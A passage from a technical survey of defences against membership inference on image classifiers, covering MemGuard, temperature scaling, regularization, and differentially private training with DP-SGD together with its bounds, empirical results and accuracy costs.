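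On a dataset of places people had visited, the attacks were between 64.6% and 81.1% accurate without the defence. When the defence added an average $\ell_1$ distortion of about 0.8, out of a possible 2, the accuracy of every attack fell to that of random guessing. The attacks included one trained on noisy confidence values and another that rounded the values to remove the noise.

But MemGuard never changes the predicted label, so it has no effect on an attacker who reads only labels. Jia and colleagues' published accuracies are enough to work out how well the gap attack would do:

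| | Locations | Texas hospitals | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 99.98% | 99.0% |
| Test accuracy | 60.3% | 51.6% | 72.0% |
| Best attack tested, no defence | 81.1% | 74.0% | 63.3% |
| Gap attack, with or without MemGuard | 69.8% | 74.2% | 63.5% |

On two of the three datasets, this one-query attack matches the best attack that Jia and colleagues ran against the undefended model. Attacks that estimate the distance to the decision boundary from labels might do better. *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (2022) points out that withholding the confidence values has the same weakness. An attacker with the model's weights can ignore MemGuard, because it adds noise after the model produces its output.

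Temperature scaling is a simpler defence that divides the logits by a constant $T$ above 1, which makes the model less confident without changing its predicted labels. Song and colleagues tried it on PGD-trained models for Yale Face and Fashion-MNIST. Membership inference became less accurate as $T$ rose, with both clean and PGD queries, and classification accuracy stayed the same.

An attacker who knows $T$ and receives all the confidence values can undo the scaling. Multiplying the logarithm of each value by $T$ gives the original logits plus a constant, which softmax cancels. The predicted labels also reveal as much about membership as before. The Fashion-MNIST model classified 96.91% of training images and 68.06% of test images correctly under PGD, so an attacker who guesses membership from whether the label is correct is right 64.4% of the time. The attack that used confidence values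 was right 64.5% of the time, so on this model those values gave the attacker almost no extra information for temperature scaling to hide.

### Reducing the fit to the training data

Regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training records too closely, does change the labels the model predicts. Song and colleagues added a penalty to PGD training that keeps the logits on clean and adversarial images statistically similar. The table compares models trained with and without this penalty.

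| | Clean test accuracy | Test accuracy under PGD | Clean query | PGD query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 96.69% | 77.63% | 61.69% | 68.83% |
| Yale Face, regularized | 94.75% | 88.52% | 60.73% | 63.14% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.88% | 68.06% | 58.32% | 64.49% |
| Fashion-MNIST, regularized | 86.98% | 78.65% | 51.19% | 51.49% |

The penalty lowered clean accuracy by two to four points, but robustness on new images rose by more than ten points. This is the best evidence that a developer can reduce the leak and improve robustness at the same time. The regularized Fashion-MNIST model leaked less than an ordinary one, on which the best attack was 57.12% accurate, but the regularized Yale Face model still had more than twice the ordinary model's membership advantage.

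Data augmentation also reduces how closely a model fits its training data. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) compared two collections of models, one of which used neither augmentation nor dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, membership inference had an AUROC of 0.874 in that collection and 0.613 in the other. On CIFAR-100 the AUROC fell only from 0.993 to 0.978, so the model was still almost fully exposed with augmentation.

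A developer can check how closely a model fits its training data without running an attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of test loss to training loss. This ratio seems a better warning sign than the gap between training and test accuracy, which Li and colleagues found only weakly correlated with LiRA's success. Like that gap, the ratio is calculated from averages, so it can hide a few exposed records.

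### Differential privacy

Training involves random choices, so the same dataset can produce many different models. Differential privacy requires that adding or changing one person's record should hardly affect how likely each model is. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, give the standard definition. A training algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible models,

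$$\Pr[M(X) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(X') \in S] + \delta$$

This privacy parameter ε is unrelated to the perturbation budget, which is also written ε. A smaller privacy ε means stronger protection. The δ is a small allowance for failure, usually well below one divided by the number of records.

The usual way to achieve this is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which changes each training step:

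1. Draw a random batch of records.
2. Compute the gradient with respect to the weights separately for each record.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$.
4. Add up the gradients, add random noise to the sum, and update the weights.

With $g_i$ for the gradient of record $i$, $L$ for the expected batch size and $\sigma$ for the noise multiplier, the update uses

$$\frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_i g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|_2}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

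The shrinking, called clipping, is the same operation as PGD's projection onto an $\ell_2$ budget. If $C = 1$, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). No record can then move the sum by more than $C$, and the noise is large enough to obscure a change of that size. A program called a privacy accountant calculates ε for the whole training run.

### The bound on membership inference

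The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let $S$ be the set of models on which an attack would call a certain record a member. If the record is in the training data, the probability of getting a model in $S$ is the attack's true positive rate (TPR) for that record. If another record takes its place, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). Therefore

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

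The table gives the largest possible true positive rate when δ is small enough to ignore.

| Privacy ε | FPR of 1% | FPR of 0.1% | FPR of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.027% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| 8 | No useful limit | No useful limit | 30% |

At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, the best possible attack on the hospital from the earlier example would flag 27 of its 1,000 patients and 990 of the 99,000 other residents. At ε = 8, $e^\varepsilon$ is about 2,981, so the formula allows an attack to find every member at the same false positive rate.

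PGD can't get around this limit, however many steps, restarts or queries it uses. By the post-processing property of differential privacy, anything computed from a private output is at least as private as that output. PGD uses the weights of a finished model to compute gradients and craft new inputs, without further access to the training data. The whole attack, including the final guess, is therefore a computation on a model that the developer has already released. The limit still holds if the attacker trains shadow models on their own data, or even knows every other record in the training set.

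The guarantee also covers only what the private algorithm releases, so a developer who computes normalization statistics from the training images must add noise to those as well. It usually protects one record, and a person may have several. CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays that Mokhtari and colleagues use, has 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient. If the accounting is per image, ε = 1 for one image becomes ε = 3 for a patient with three, and the limit at a 1% false positive rate rises from 2.7% to about 20%.

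For the same reason, Mokhtari and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they write that private training "provably prevents" membership inference, model inversion and data extraction. Private training limits these attacks by an amount that depends on ε. A face classifier trained on many photographs of each person could satisfy differential privacy for every photograph and still reveal what the people look like.

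### Attacks on privately trained models

In practice, attacks fail even when the privacy guarantee is far too weak for the bound to rule them out. Brännvall trained both the targets and 64 shadow models with DP-SGD, so the attacker knew about the defence. The table gives LiRA's results on CIFAR-10.

| Noise multiplier | Privacy ε | Test accuracy | Members found at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No guarantee | 76.1% | 15.0% |
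| 0.01 | Over 1,000,000 | 71.6% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | Over 10,000 | 71.2% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 6.7 | 54.1% | 1.0% |

With a noise multiplier of 0.01, the formal guarantee is worthless, yet LiRA finds less than a third as many members. With a multiplier of 1, LiRA does no better than guessing, although the bound at ε = 6.7 would still allow a perfect attack. Carlini and colleagues had also found that clipping alone weakened LiRA considerably and that a very small amount of noise reduced it to chance.

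The bound probably overstates what an attacker who sees only the final model can learn, because it has to cover the worst possible dataset and record, and an attacker who sees every noisy update during training. The difference may also exist because today's attacks miss leaks that a better attack would find. A developer who adds a little noise and relies on LiRA's failure has evidence only that LiRA fails on average across many records, which doesn't guarantee any individual's privacy.

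Optimizing the query doesn't seem to make the attack effective against DP-SGD. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* reports results for a CIFAR-10 ResNet trained with DP-SGD and a noise multiplier of 0.2. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Canary, which perturbs each record to separate the attacker's own models, found 0.12% of members. LiRA, which uses unaltered records, found 0.13%.

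Ali and colleagues are more optimistic about perturbed queries, because AMIA kept its lead over offline LiRA on privately trained MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, although every attack became weaker. But those networks had ε = 1.56, at which no attack can find more than about 4.8% of members on average at a false positive rate of 1%. The test had only about 100 members, so this limit is about five of them, and chance could account for much of the lead. They didn't try the stronger attack, which makes the perturbations on privately trained shadow models, because of the computation involved.

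Private training also works against attacks on image generators. *DIME* (2026) trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, on 1,000 photographs of celebrities and tested five attacks on them. Without differential privacy, the attacks identified between 10.2% and 22.4% of the training photographs at a false positive rate of 1%. When the models were trained with DP-SGD at ε = 1, 4 or 10, no attack identified more than 1.8%. *DIME* calls DP-SGD a "complete defense", which is true of these five attacks, but the privacy guarantee at ε = 10 rules out almost no attacks.

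### The cost in accuracy

Achieving a meaningful ε can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In Brännvall's tests, a noise multiplier of 1 gave an ε between 5.7 and 8.9. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 77.3% on purchase records, from 40.0% to 9.0% on CIFAR-100, and from 66.4% to 7.1% on location data. The CIFAR-10 network lost 12.7 points before any noise was added, mostly because DP-SGD can't use batch normalization, which mixes information from different records.

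Starting from a model trained on public data helps a lot. Mokhtari and colleagues measured this on EyePACS, which has 35,126 training photographs of retinas, graded for eye disease caused by diabetes. The table gives the AUROC of the diagnosis in per cent, where 50 is no better than guessing.

| Starting point | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public data | 63.7 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
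| Public photographs (ImageNet) | 69.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 83.6 |

At ε = 8, the privately trained network scores only two or three points lower than the same network trained without privacy. But a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool would compare it with the best published non-private model, which scores 95.1. The pretrained network's score also falls by 11 points as ε decreases from 8 to 1, the range in which the bound on membership inference becomes useful. Its privacy guarantee covers the retina photographs but not the public images used for pretraining.

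Progress on standard test sets may not carry over to medicine. A network pretrained on ImageNet reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, but CIFAR-10's images of everyday objects look much more like ImageNet photographs than images of retinas do.

Some researchers reduce the drawbacks of differential privacy by protecting only part of the data. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) treats the labels as public and protects only the inputs, by adding randomness to the softmax outputs during training. This would suit a dataset whose labels aren't sensitive, but not one whose labels are patients' diagnoses.

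### Training that is both private and robust

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about a record, but it does nothing to stop PGD from fooling the model and may even make this easier. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* argues that clipping and noise slow training and make decision boundaries less smooth, so private models tend to be less robust. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) gives this some theoretical support. Its upper bound on the loss under attack includes a privacy-noise term that grows with the square root of the number of training steps. A higher upper bound allows for worse robustness but does not prove it. Torp and colleagues cite earlier studies on both sides, including one by Zhang and Bu (2023) in which private models were also robust.

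The obvious remedy is to combine DP-SGD with adversarial training. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* warns that the two conflict in practice, because training on altered copies of each record takes more time and memory, and the developer must account for the copies' effect on privacy. The accounting needn't be a serious obstacle, because if PGD computes each adversarial example from one record and the current weights, the resulting gradient still depends on only that record. The developer can then clip it and add noise as usual without changing ε. Using several altered copies of one record also leaves ε unchanged if the developer averages their gradients before clipping.

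The extra computation and the loss of accuracy are harder to avoid. Adversarial training is already slow, and DP-SGD also needs a separate gradient for every record. Both methods lower accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training also has to fit its perturbed images closely, which DP-SGD's clipping and noise are designed to prevent.

Differentially private training can still help protect a model against corrupted training data, because it limits how much any one record can change the model and therefore how much damage one corrupted record can do. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses such training to prove that a classifier withstands an attacker who both corrupts some training records and later perturbs the input.
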